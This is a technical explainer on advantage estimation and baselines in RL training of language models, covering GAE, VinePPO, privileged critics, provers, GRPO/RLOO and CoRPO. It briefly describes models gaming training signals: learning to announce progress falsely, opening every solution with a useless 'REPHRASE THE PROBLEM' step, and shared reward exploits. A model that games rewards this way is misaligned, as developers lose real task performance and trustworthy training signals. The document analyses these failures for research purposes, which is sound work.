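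For example, suppose a model solves a problem in four steps. Its estimated chances of success before each step are 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.75, and the answer turns out to be correct, for a reward of 1. With γ = 1, the credits are:

| Step | Chance before the step | One-step credit (λ = 0) | λ = 0.5 | Full-return credit (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | +0.27 | +0.70 |
| 2 | 0.30 | +0.50 | +0.54 | +0.70 |
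| 3 | 0.80 | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The first step did not change the chance of success, but it gets as much full-return credit as the second step, which supplied the key idea. The third step slightly lowered the chance of success, but it still gets positive full-return credit because the response succeeded.

If the estimates are correct, these errors average to zero. After the first step, 30% of continuations succeed, each giving the step a credit of +0.7, and 70% fail, each giving it −0.3, so its average credit is zero. After the second step, 80% succeed and 20% fail, so its average credit is 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.5. Both columns describe the same advantages, but full-return credit must be averaged over many responses to show them.

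Lowering either γ or λ makes the update less noisy but can bias it. Schulman and colleagues note that γ < 1 biases the update toward short-term effects even when the critic is perfect, while λ < 1 adds bias only when the critic is wrong. In their experiments with simulated walking robots, the best λ was much lower than the best γ.

Pan and colleagues' algorithm estimates advantages without first learning V or Q. A network assigns a number to each action, constrained so that the numbers in each state average to zero when weighted by the policy. Training adjusts these numbers so that their sum along an episode matches the return as closely as possible. In tests on a synthetic task and two collections of video games, the algorithm outperformed generalized advantage estimation in most environments.

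### When a wrong critic biases the update

At λ = 1, the critic contributes only V(sₜ), which is estimated before the action is taken. Even a badly wrong critic therefore makes the updates noisier without changing their average.

At lower values of λ, the critic's estimate after the action replaces part of the real return, so errors in that estimate can change what training rewards. Suppose a model can either check its work or confidently announce that the solution is nearly complete. It succeeds 60% of the time after checking and 40% of the time after the announcement. It takes each action half the time, so V is 50%. The critic correctly estimates 60% after the check, but it estimates 80% after the announcement because it treats confidence as a sign of progress.

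| Action | True chance afterwards | Critic's estimate | One-step credit | Average full-return credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the work | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Announce progress | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

With one-step credit, the model learns to make announcements. If one more step remains before the grade, the announcement's average credit is 0.3 − 0.4λ, which exceeds the check's whenever λ is below 0.5. More data will not correct this while the critic keeps making the same mistake. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise because bias can lead an algorithm to settle on a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

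The bias comes from errors that differ between possible next steps. If the critic overestimated both outcomes by 0.2, both actions would gain 0.2 in credit, which would act like a baseline and leave the average gradient unchanged.

The choice of λ needs care when responses are long. When the only reward comes at the end, its weight in the credit for a token n tokens earlier is λⁿ. At λ = 0.95 and n = 100, this weight is about 0.6%, so nearly all the credit comes from the critic's estimates.

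### What critics know about reasoning steps

For years, developers commonly trained language models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO relies on a critic, usually a second copy of the language model that outputs a number instead of text. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such a critic estimates the value of individual reasoning steps.

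The VinePPO paper compares training with a critic to a method that needs none. A program can have a language model continue from any partial response, which is rarely possible in a physical environment. VinePPO therefore samples nine continuations from the current policy at each reasoning step and uses the fraction that reach the correct answer as its estimate of V. Every token in a step gets the same credit, which is the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it. The policy doesn't train on these extra continuations.

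This gives one-step credit without a critic's bias, because the sampled estimates are correct on average, but they are still noisy. If the true chance is 0.5, an estimate from nine continuations has a standard error of about 0.17.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion, on grade-school problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. They tuned the settings for PPO and used the same ones for VinePPO, changing only how it estimated advantages. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy with both models on both datasets, and the gap was larger on the harder problems. On MATH, it matched PPO's best accuracy in one-ninth as many updates with RhoMath and about a third as many with DeepSeekMath. Each round of VinePPO took up to five times as long with RhoMath and twice as long with DeepSeekMath, but it still reached that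 accuracy 3.0 times as fast with RhoMath and 1.5 times as fast with DeepSeekMath.

The VinePPO paper estimated the true value of intermediate steps in DeepSeekMath's solutions to MATH problems by averaging the rewards of 256 continuations from each step. The critic's estimates started out inaccurate, and eventually about 65% of them fell within 0.05 of this value. For VinePPO, 70–90% did throughout training. A second test sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether each method gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance.

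The critic explained between 70% and 90% of the variance in returns across the tasks, so it did not look undertrained by the usual measure. But a critic can predict returns well by recognising which problems are hard, without being able to tell a good next step from a bad one. Recognising hard problems helps a baseline at λ = 1, whereas one-step credit requires distinguishing good steps from bad ones.

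The critic's errors also grew as a solution progressed, while VinePPO's shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic relied on memorization, since early steps resemble its training data and later ones vary more. VinePPO's estimates were more accurate near the end because the continuations from there tended to agree.

Most steps had little or no advantage over the one before. In one example, a single step supplied the insight, and the model solved the problem every time from there on. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that only a small fraction of token positions carry the useful signal. An advantage can be near zero because the alternatives are equally good or because the policy almost never chooses them. The (1 − π) identity shows that the advantage alone cannot distinguish these cases.

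VinePPO's experiments used small models and fairly short solutions. Sampling nine continuations per step takes a lot of compute when responses are tens of thousands of tokens long, so an accurate critic would still be useful.

### Critics with access to the answer

A critic's estimates never reach the user, so developers can show the critic information they hide from the policy. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, call such a critic a privileged value function. Their critic reads the policy's partial response and either the reference solution or the policy's other responses to the same prompt, with their rewards. Researchers had already used similar critics for simulated robots.

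Suppose the model has entered a wrong digit in a half-finished Sudoku. An ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to detect the error, and might estimate a 50% chance of success. A critic with the completed grid can compare the digits and lower its estimate to 5%. If the model fails, its next token gets a weight of −0.05 instead of −0.5, because the mistake came earlier. If every digit so far is right, the critic with the completed grid might estimate 90%, and a failure from there would give the next token a weight of −0.9.

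Giving the critic the solution changes the baseline but leaves the expected update unchanged. The policy does not receive the solution as input, and the critic computes the baseline before the policy samples the next token, so the baseline does not depend on which token that is.

The same reasoning rules out giving the critic some kinds of information. If its input includes the token being judged, its estimate already includes that token's effect, and an exact critic would leave the token with an average credit of zero. If the input includes the final grade, the critic can predict the return perfectly, and then every advantage is zero. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore exclude later tokens, the response's own reward and any feedback the response produces.

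Giving the critic extra information can help in two ways. A prompt usually determines its reference solution, so an ideal critic could reach the same estimate without seeing the solution, which only makes the calculation easier for a real critic. In other tasks, the prompt doesn't contain the information at all. For example, if a faulty test rejects every solution to a coding problem, a critic given the test may predict failure from the start. The comparison then holds the bad luck of the faulty test fixed, so the model isn't penalized for failing.

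Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on three kinds of task. Reasoning Gym contains automatically generated puzzles. In CodeIO, the model gives the output of a program or an input that would produce a given output. In the Sudoku task, it fills in one cell per turn. All main experiments used λ = 1, so the critics could affect learning only by changing the noise. The group mean in the table is the average reward of all responses to the same prompt.

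| Task | Extra information for the critic | Responses per prompt | Runs per method | Final training reward, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Correct answer | 1 | 2 | Informed critic, ordinary critic |
| Reasoning Gym | Correct answer | 8 | 2 | Informed critic, ordinary critic, group mean |
| CodeIO | Three other responses and their rewards | 4 | 3 | Informed critic, group mean, ordinary critic |
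| Sudoku | Completed grid | 4 | 3 | Informed critic, group mean, ordinary critic |

The informed critic's lead over the ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku and smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight responses. Its advantage in predicting returns was also largest on Sudoku and smallest in that Reasoning Gym setting, which supports the idea that better predictions caused the gains.

The comparison between the critics is fair, since both used the same hardware and training settings. The comparison with the group mean is weaker because, for example, training on Reasoning Gym with eight responses took four eight-GPU machines with a critic and two with the group mean. The results also measure reward during training rather than accuracy on new problems, and they come from only two or three runs per method.

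A further experiment on Reasoning Gym tested λ = 0.999888, which leaves the final reward with about 40% of its weight after 8,192 tokens. This small reduction from 1 significantly improved results with both critics. Many earlier comparisons tested λ = 1 only against much lower values such as 0.95, and may have missed a useful range in between.

### Trusting the critic gradually

A critic is least reliable at the start of training, when it has seen few responses. Venkatraman and colleagues propose a mixture called TETHER:

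b = (1 − ρ) × leave-one-out average + ρ × V(sₜ)

The leave-one-out average is the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Subtracting it compares the response with a fresh attempt from the beginning, while subtracting V compares it with a fresh continuation from the current point. Training starts with ρ = 0. After each batch, the algorithm finds the ρ that would have best predicted the returns and moves a running average 5% of the way toward it. The new value applies only to the next batch, because fitting ρ to a response's own reward would make the baseline depend on that response.

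A mixture can be more accurate than either baseline alone when their errors differ. If the leave-one-out average is 0.2 too low on one prompt and the critic is 0.2 too high, ρ = 0.5 gives the correct value. EVPO, another method from 2026, uses either the critic or the group average for each batch. This choice may work better when batches are too small to estimate a good mixture or when the critic changes quickly.

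Venkatraman and colleagues tested TETHER with an ordinary critic on Reasoning Gym, CodeIO, Sudoku and MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems. They used the newer Qwen3.5-4B for MiniF2F. The combination earned more reward than the critic alone on all four tasks. It also beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and MiniF2F and matched it on CodeIO, but fell short of it on Sudoku.

Sudoku was also where ρ rose highest, even though the critic alone did worst there. They hypothesize that the critic eventually became useful, but that relying on its poor estimates early in training slowed the policy down. If so, a critic's final accuracy does not reliably indicate whether it was safe to use from the start.

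### When another policy finishes the task

In every comparison so far, the current policy completes the response after the step being judged. If that policy is weak and fails from almost every point, good and bad steps alike have advantages near zero. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much each step helps another policy, which they call the prover.

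Write μ for the prover. Its advantage, A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s), is the change in the prover's chance of success when it takes over after the step instead of before it. Setlur and colleagues add this to the ordinary credit, so that each step gets the weight

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

where α sets the prover's influence. Choosing the policy as its own prover would achieve nothing new. The sum would be (1 + α)Q^π − αV^π, and since V^π is a valid baseline, the average update would only be 1 + α times as large.

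A different prover changes what training rewards. Suppose a model can start a geometry problem with an elegant construction or with brute-force algebra:

| First step | Policy's chance of success | Prover's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Algebra | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The policy currently does better with algebra, so an ordinary advantage favours algebra. With any α above 0.125, the combined weight favours the construction. This helps training if the policy later learns to finish the construction, and hurts it otherwise. No baseline in the strict sense can reverse the average preference between two actions in this way.

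The prover's influence also depends on crediting each step only with its own progress. Suppose the prover's chance of success is 0.2 at the start, 0.6 after one step and 0.5 after two, and the third step completes a correct answer. The progress credits are +0.4, −0.1 and +0.5, which add up to 0.8, the final reward of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.2. If the algorithm credited each step with the sum of all progress from that point on, the prover's later estimates would cancel in the same way, leaving the ordinary return minus the prover's estimate from before the step, which is a valid baseline.

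A very strong prover is a poor choice because it can succeed from almost anywhere, including after a useless step. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with best-of-K provers, which sample K responses from the policy and succeed if any is correct. If the policy's chance of success after a step is Q, the prover's is 1 − (1 − Q)^K. For a good step with Q = 0.15 and a poor one with Q = 0.05, the gap changes as follows:

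| K | Chance after the good step | Chance after the poor step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The paper's theoretical analysis gives two requirements for a good prover. Its advantages must vary enough across the policy's likely steps, and its ranking of those steps must not conflict too strongly with the policy's own. A prover can meet both requirements without being better than the policy at solving problems.

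Experiments by Setlur and colleagues supported this. They trained models to predict the prover's advantages and first used them to guide a search through partial solutions to MATH problems. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. A 27-billion-parameter model did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover.

In reinforcement learning with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, adding the prover's credit raised test accuracy by more than 7% compared with training on final answers alone, and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The smaller model was the better prover for both, although the policies overtook it within a few updates. Part of the benefit came from failed responses, where training on final answers discourages every step equally but the prover's credit can still reward the steps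 that made progress.

Subtracting V^μ was essential in practice. When Setlur and colleagues used Q^μ in place of A^μ, the policy learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A prover can often solve a problem after this step, so Q^μ is positive, but it could have solved the problem just as well without it. In an idealised update over every possible action, the two rewards are equivalent because V^μ does not depend on the step. But with a limited number of samples, the positive credit reinforced this useless step each time it appeared, and training did not recover.

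Setlur and colleagues describe VinePPO as the special case in which the policy is its own prover. In their toy task, where the algorithm had nearly exact advantages, a separate prover helped far more than better estimates of the policy's own advantages could. VinePPO's gains over PPO came from replacing an inaccurate critic, so this result does not contradict them. Setlur and colleagues leave open how to choose a good prover for a policy that keeps changing, and suggest training the two together.

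More recent self-distillation methods also evaluate a policy's steps using a policy with different information. In SDPO, a 2026 method, the current model acts as a teacher by reading feedback on its finished response and producing new probabilities for each token, and training moves the original policy toward them. Unlike a privileged critic, this teacher can use feedback that the response itself produced. However, the training objective is different, as Venkatraman and colleagues point out, and the teacher may favour reasoning that the policy could not have found without the extra information.

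## Group-mean baselines: the model's other answers to the same prompt

Developers can estimate the policy's average reward on a prompt by training a critic, or by having the model answer the prompt several times and averaging the scores. The averaged baseline needs no second model, and the answers also serve as training data.

Suppose the model writes K responses to one prompt and they earn rewards r₁ to r_K. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each response with the average of the others:

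Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (K − 1)

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which spread widely after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 reasoning model, subtracts the average of the whole group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of all rewards) / K

The original GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without the division, this is nearly the same as leave-one-out, which subtracts the mean reward of the other answers. If one answer in eight succeeds, leave-one-out gives the success 1 − 0 = +1 and each failure 0 − 1/7 = −1/7, while the group mean gives +7/8 and −1/8.

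Including a response's own reward in its baseline seems to break the rule that the baseline must not depend on the sampled response. But the group mean is 1/K times the response's own reward plus (K − 1)/K times the leave-one-out average, so

rᵢ − group mean = (K − 1)/K × (rᵢ − leave-one-out average)

Every advantage shrinks by the same factor, 7/8 in a group of eight, so multiplying the learning rate by 8/7 cancels the difference. This assumes that all groups are the same size and that the grader scores each response independently of the others.

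The leave-one-out advantage equals the average of rᵢ − rⱼ over the other responses j, so it compares each response with K − 1 real attempts at the same prompt. The comparison holds fixed only the prompt and anything that affects every answer to it, such as a faulty test that lowers all the rewards equally.

A small group gives a noisy estimate of the average reward. If the rewards have variance σ², the leave-one-out advantage for a group of K answers has variance σ² × (1 + 1/(K − 1)). Compared with an exact value function, a group of two doubles the variance, a group of four raises it by a third, and a group of sixteen raises it by a fifteenth, so adding answers to an already large group reduces the variance only slightly. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write a short thought before predicting the next token of a text. The model's average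 benchmark score was 41.4% with four thoughts per group, 42.2% with sixteen and 41.8% with thirty-two.

### One weight for every token

A group baseline gives every token in a response the same advantage. A wrong turn in a successful solution therefore gets +0.875, just as the correct steps do. As with full-return credit, the model needs many responses to learn that the wrong turn was a mistake.

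If all eight responses begin with the same sentence, its tokens receive no net credit. The gradient for that sentence is the same in each response and the eight advantages sum to zero, so an update on fresh samples neither reinforces nor discourages the sentence, whatever its effect on the rewards.

The cancellation depends on how the algorithm averages over tokens. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for GRPO, which averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so a token in a 200-token response counts ten times as much as one in a 2,000-token response. If the successes are shorter than the failures, training reinforces their shared opening even though it didn't contribute to the difference. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, restores the cancellation by averaging over all the tokens in the group together.

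### Habits that every answer shares

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question with a bulleted list 99% of the time, for a reward of 0.2, and with prose 1% of the time, for a reward of 1. The chance that all eight answers in a group are lists is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Every answer in such a group earns 0.2, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same would happen if every answer earned 1.

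When one prose answer appears among seven lists, its leave-one-out advantage is +0.8, while each list gets −0.11. Training therefore goes long stretches without any update, with an occasional strong update toward prose. The average update is the same as with any other valid baseline. For a policy with one logit per answer and a learning rate of 1, the prose logit rises by an average of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.8 ≈ 0.008 per response.

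With a fixed baseline of 0.5, every list would get an advantage of −0.3, even in groups with no prose. Training would then make lists less likely and everything else the model might write more likely, and some of that may be worse. A group baseline discourages lists only when the same group contains a better answer.

Rarer alternatives take longer to appear in training. If the model writes prose once in a million answers, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight contains any. Larger groups help less than they seem to. A group of 64 has a 47% chance of containing an alternative that appears in 1% of answers, but eight groups of eight together have the same chance and take the same compute to generate. The same problem arises when the shared habit is an exploit that earns every answer the same undeserved reward.

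### What happens to unanimous groups

With pass/fail rewards, the model's answers to a very hard or very easy prompt often all get the same reward. Verma (2026) calls this "advantage collapse" and devotes two chapters to it in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook for developers with one or a few GPUs. When rewards stay at zero, Verma advises first checking whether rewards vary within groups and whether the answer-extraction program works.

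Unanimous groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, take computing power to generate but produce no update. DAPO discards them and draws other prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups, a procedure called dynamic sampling. Another option is to keep resampling the same prompt until its rewards differ. Unlike dynamic sampling, this changes how much each prompt counts.

Let g be the average update from a prompt's groups, counting unanimous groups as zero, and let q be the chance that a group is mixed. Only mixed groups contribute to g, so the average update per mixed group is g/q. When DAPO replaces unanimous groups with groups from other prompts, each prompt's share of the batch becomes proportional to q. Its contribution is then proportional to q × g/q = g, so the replacement scales every prompt's contribution by the same factor. If half of all groups are unanimous, the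 average update per batch doubles, and so does the number of responses the model must generate.

When developers resample each prompt until it yields a mixed group, every prompt supplies exactly one group and contributes g/q. For groups of eight:

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | Relative weight with other prompts as replacements | Relative weight with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1 | 1.01 |
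| 10% | 57% | 1 | 1.76 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 1 | 12.9 |

Prompts with a 90% success rate get the same weight as those with 10%, and 99% gets the same weight as 1%, so resampling gives extra weight to prompts at both extremes. On very hard prompts, it comes close to maximizing the logarithm of the success rate, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as one from 1% to 2%. A developer may want that, but it differs from maximizing the average success rate.

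### Is the group mean biased?

Yang and colleagues studied the average reward within mixed groups. For a true success rate p and a group of K responses with pass/fail rewards, it is

(p − p^K) / (1 − (1 − p)^K − p^K)

On a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and K = 8, this gives 0.1/0.57, or about 0.176. Leaving out the 43% of groups in which every answer fails spreads the same successes over fewer groups, which inflates the measured success rate. On an easy prompt with p = 0.9, the average is 0.824, which is too low. At p = 0.5 there is no distortion. If a prompt's success rate is below one in eight, every mixed group of eight overstates it, since the group contains at least one success.

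The word "biased" in the title applies only after this selection. As Yang and colleagues say, the group mean averages exactly p over all groups. Leaving out unanimous groups doesn't distort the total update, because they contribute nothing to it.

When p = 0.1, the true advantage of a failed answer is −0.1. With leave-one-out advantages, a failed answer in a mixed group gets −0.19 on average, which is too negative. But 48% of failed answers come from groups in which the other seven also fail, and these get zero. The average over all failed answers is therefore 0.52 × (−0.19) ≈ −0.1, which matches the true advantage.

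Yang and colleagues are more concerned about rare answers. They show that a correct answer to a hard prompt gets too little credit and a wrong answer to an easy prompt gets too small a penalty. With p = 0.1 and K = 8, a correct answer in a mixed group has an average advantage of 0.7875, while its true advantage is 0.9. But almost all of that gap comes from the factor (K − 1)/K, here 7/8, which shrinks every advantage. A leave-one-out baseline gives 0.9. The penalty for a wrong answer at p = 0.9 is too small for the same reason.

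To look for the effect in practice, they took prompts on which Qwen3-4B-Base had given exactly one correct answer in eight, and sampled 128 answers to each. On 24 of 50 prompts from the MATH dataset, and 15 of 50 from another, fewer than one in eight of the sampled answers were correct, so the estimate from the original eight had been too high. The formula fixes the true success rate, but these prompts were selected by their observed rate, so this isn't a direct test of it.

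### A remedy that reweights by difficulty

Yang and colleagues propose history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting, or HA-DW. It keeps a running estimate C of the model's accuracy across recent batches and treats a prompt as hard if its group mean falls below C. It then multiplies each advantage by a constant and by

exp(± |group mean − C|)

The sign is positive for correct answers to hard prompts and wrong answers to easy ones, and negative for the rest.

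Suppose C is 0.5 and one answer in eight is correct. Leaving the constant aside, the correct answer's advantage rises from 0.875 to 1.27, and each wrong answer's shrinks from −0.125 to −0.086. Making correct answers more likely and making wrong answers less likely both raise the success rate. In a large group with the same proportion of successes, their combined effect is 1.46 × 0.875 + 0.69 × 0.125 = 1.36 times as strong as it would be without HA-DW. The factor is also 1.36 for a prompt with a success rate of 87.5%, but it is 1 at 50%. HA-DW therefore changes how much prompts count relative to one another, much as resampling does.

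They trained two Qwen3 models and a Llama model on MATH problems with GRPO, DAPO and a third group-based method, GSPO. Adding HA-DW raised average accuracy in all nine combinations of model and method, by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points on five mathematics benchmarks and by 1.6 to 3.4 points on two coding benchmarks. Individual scores fell in 3 of 63 comparisons. With GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, the mathematics average rose from 46.5% to 48.7%. On MATH500, that model's gain came mainly from the hardest problems. HA-DW made responses longer, but its average was still 48.0% when both methods had the same budget of generated tokens.

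It is less clear that the gains come from correcting a bias. Increasing the group size from 8 to 16 reduces the distortion at p = 0.1 from 0.076 to 0.023, yet it raised the mathematics average only to 47.0%. If the distortion were the main problem, the larger groups should have recovered more of the gain. The extra weight on hard prompts seems to explain the gains better.

### Reinforcing the least bad answer

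With pass/fail rewards, a failed answer can never have a positive advantage, because the group mean is never below the reward for failing. Graded rewards can give a wrong answer a positive advantage. For example, if seven wrong answers earn −2 and another earns −1, the group mean is −1.875, and the answer that earned −1 gets an advantage of +0.875.

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that training should never reinforce a failed answer. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect, by giving each a confidence rating. The model earned 1 for rating the correct solution far higher and 0.5 for rating it slightly higher. A tie or a slight preference for the wrong solution earned −1, and a strong preference for it earned −2. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of all responses failed but still received positive advantages.

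Their remedy keeps the baseline from falling below a threshold for correctness:

baseline = max(threshold, group mean)

In the CoRPO paper's task, the threshold is 0. Every failed answer then has a negative advantage, even when all answers in the group get the same reward and GRPO would give each an advantage of zero. Once the group's average reward exceeds the threshold, CoRPO is the same as GRPO, and correct answers are compared with one another.

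The table covers separate models trained on coding and mathematics, each tested on both. It gives accuracy averaged over 16 attempts and the share of problems the model judged correctly at least once in 16.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average accuracy, GRPO | Average accuracy, CoRPO | At least once in 16, GRPO | At least once in 16, CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
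| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% | 83.4% | 83.9% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject it was trained on and slightly better on the other. Garg and colleagues take this as evidence that it learns more transferable reasoning. The results fit that reading, but the gains are only 0.2 to 1.5 points, and at most half a point for the mathematics-trained model.

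### The case for reinforcing it

A month before CoRPO appeared, Hatamizadeh and colleagues defended the opposite view. Their method, RLP, rewards a thought by how much it raises the log-probability of the next token in the text, compared with a prediction made without a thought. The reward is negative when the thought makes the prediction worse. RLP multiplies the group-mean advantage by K/(K − 1), which makes it identical to the leave-one-out advantage.

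Their example has four equally likely thoughts with rewards of −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3. The last gets an advantage of +0.33 even though it is harmful. After one update, its probability rises from 25% to 29%, the worst thought's falls to 21%, and the average reward improves from −0.550 to −0.528. They argue that moving probability from worse thoughts to less bad ones is progress, even if none of them helps yet. They then assume, rather than calculate, that the last thought's reward rises to −0.10 and then to +0.05 over the next two rounds.

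Hatamizadeh and colleagues are right about the average effect of the leave-one-out baseline. It gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward, so small enough steps raise that reward on average, whether the rewards are positive or negative.

The same reasoning applies to CoRPO, which favours the same answers as GRPO on average, setting aside spread normalization. A fixed threshold is a valid baseline, so it leaves the average update unchanged even when it makes every weight negative. CoRPO uses the larger of the threshold and the group mean, which complicates this only slightly. In a group of eight, a response's own reward makes up one-eighth of the mean, so CoRPO shrinks the gap between two rewards by at most an eighth.

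The worry about the least bad answer is still justified, because that answer can displace a correct one. Suppose the judging model has three possible answers with separate logits. The table shows the effect of one average update with a learning rate of 1.

| Answer | Reward | Probability before | Advantage | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently wrong | −2 | 20% | −0.82 | 15.6% |
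| Mildly wrong | −1 | 79% | +0.18 | 83.5% |
| Correct | +1 | 1% | +2.18 | 0.94% |

The average reward rises from −1.18 to −1.14, as the theory predicts, but the correct answer becomes less likely even though it has by far the largest advantage. The average change in an answer's logit is its advantage times its probability. This is 0.14 for the mildly wrong answer and only 0.02 for the correct one, because the model rarely gives the correct answer. Hatamizadeh and colleagues illustrate their argument with an equation in which each answer's probability grows in proportion to its advantage, so the correct answer would grow fastest. That equation describes the natural policy gradient rather than the ordinary one.

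As the confidently wrong answers disappear, the probability of the correct answer starts to rise again. But by then the model gives the mildly wrong answer more than 95% of the time, and most groups of eight contain nothing else, much as in the bulleted-list example. Those groups produce no update with a group-mean baseline, but with CoRPO's threshold they push the model away from the mildly wrong answer.

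CoRPO's effect must therefore come mostly from how individual updates vary around their average. Early in CoRPO training, positive advantages contributed about 0.3 times as much to the loss as negative ones, whereas under GRPO the two contributed about equally. This fits Chung and colleagues' finding that a high baseline keeps the policy spread out for longer. A high baseline is also risky when an older policy supplies the samples, since Arnal and colleagues saw training collapse once the baseline reached that policy's average reward.

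Neither baseline helps if the scores of failed answers don't reflect the answers' quality. Giving all failed answers the same reward would remove the misleading differences, along with any useful information in their scores.

### Why RLP's reference score cancels

In RLP, the prediction without a thought comes from a slowly updated copy of the model. Call its log-probability for the next token s, and let uᵢ be the log-probability after thought i. The reward is uᵢ − s. Every thought in a group precedes the same token, so s is the same for all of them, and centring the group removes it:

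(uᵢ − s) − (average of u − s) = uᵢ − average of u

Adding 1 to every reward in the four-thought example would make them all positive, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. All four thoughts would then be helpful, but the advantages and the update would be the same. RLP therefore compares each thought only with other thoughts, not with skipping thought. The model must also write at least one token of thought each time, so it cannot learn from these rewards to skip thinking when thinking makes the prediction worse.

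Hatamizadeh and colleagues give the reference copy a larger role, saying that its slow updating discourages reward hacking. They tested four update rates, and the average benchmark scores, from the fastest rate to the slowest, were 38.8%, 39.2%, 39.5% and 39.2%. According to their equations, the update rate cannot affect training, so these differences probably reflect chance variation between runs or a software detail that the equations leave out.

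The reference score is still useful for monitoring whether thinking helps. It would also affect training if RLP used CoRPO's baseline with a threshold of 0. Any thought that did worse than no thought would then have a negative advantage, even if it was the best in its group.

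## Dividing by the group's spread

After subtracting the group mean, the original GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they are spread:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Subtracting the group's average shows how much better a response scored than that average, and dividing by the group's spread turns this into a measure of how unusual the score was within the group. If seven essays score 0.50 and an eighth scores 0.58, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had scored 0.9 and the others 0.1.

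Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves these advantages unchanged. In a group of two, the better response gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards were 0.51 and 0.50 or 1 and 0, so a trivial difference in reward can produce as large an update as an important one.

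Much like the earlier comparisons with a reference answer, training on pairs therefore rewards winning and can favour an approach that usually wins even if another has a higher average reward.

With pass/fail rewards, the formula depends only on the fraction p of the group that passes. The variance of the rewards is p(1 − p), so the advantages are

success: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

failure: −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

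| Passes in a group of eight | Success, mean subtracted | Success, also divided | Failure, mean subtracted | Failure, also divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 | +2.65 | −0.125 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.500 | +1.00 | −0.500 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.125 | +0.38 | −0.875 | −2.65 |

Unanimous groups have no spread, and their advantages stay at zero.

### What training maximizes after the division

The proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged does not apply to dividing by the group's spread. Division scales the update by a different amount on each prompt.

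In a very large group, p is the model's true success rate on the prompt. Subtracting the mean gives an average update in the direction of ∇p, the gradient of the success rate. Dividing by the spread turns this into

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

The equality follows from the chain rule. The derivative of arcsin u is 1/√(1 − u²), and the derivative of √p is 1/(2√p), so the factor of 2 cancels. GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts instead of the average success rate.

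Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this as one case of a general result. If each response's weight depends only on whether it passed and how many of the others did, the average update is the gradient of some function of p, and the choice of weights determines the function. For GRPO, the function moves from the arcsine back toward p as developers increase the small constant they add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

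On a single prompt, raising the arcsine and raising p are the same goal, because each increases with the other. When many prompts share a model's parameters, the division changes how much each prompt counts. A small gain in success rate has a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at p = 0.1 and 10 at p = 0.01. The weights are symmetric around p = 0.5, so a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time also gets a weight of 10.

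Training can then lower the average success rate. If an update raises one prompt's success rate from 1% to 3% and lowers another's from 55% to 50%, the average falls by 1.5 percentage points, but the arcsine objective rises.

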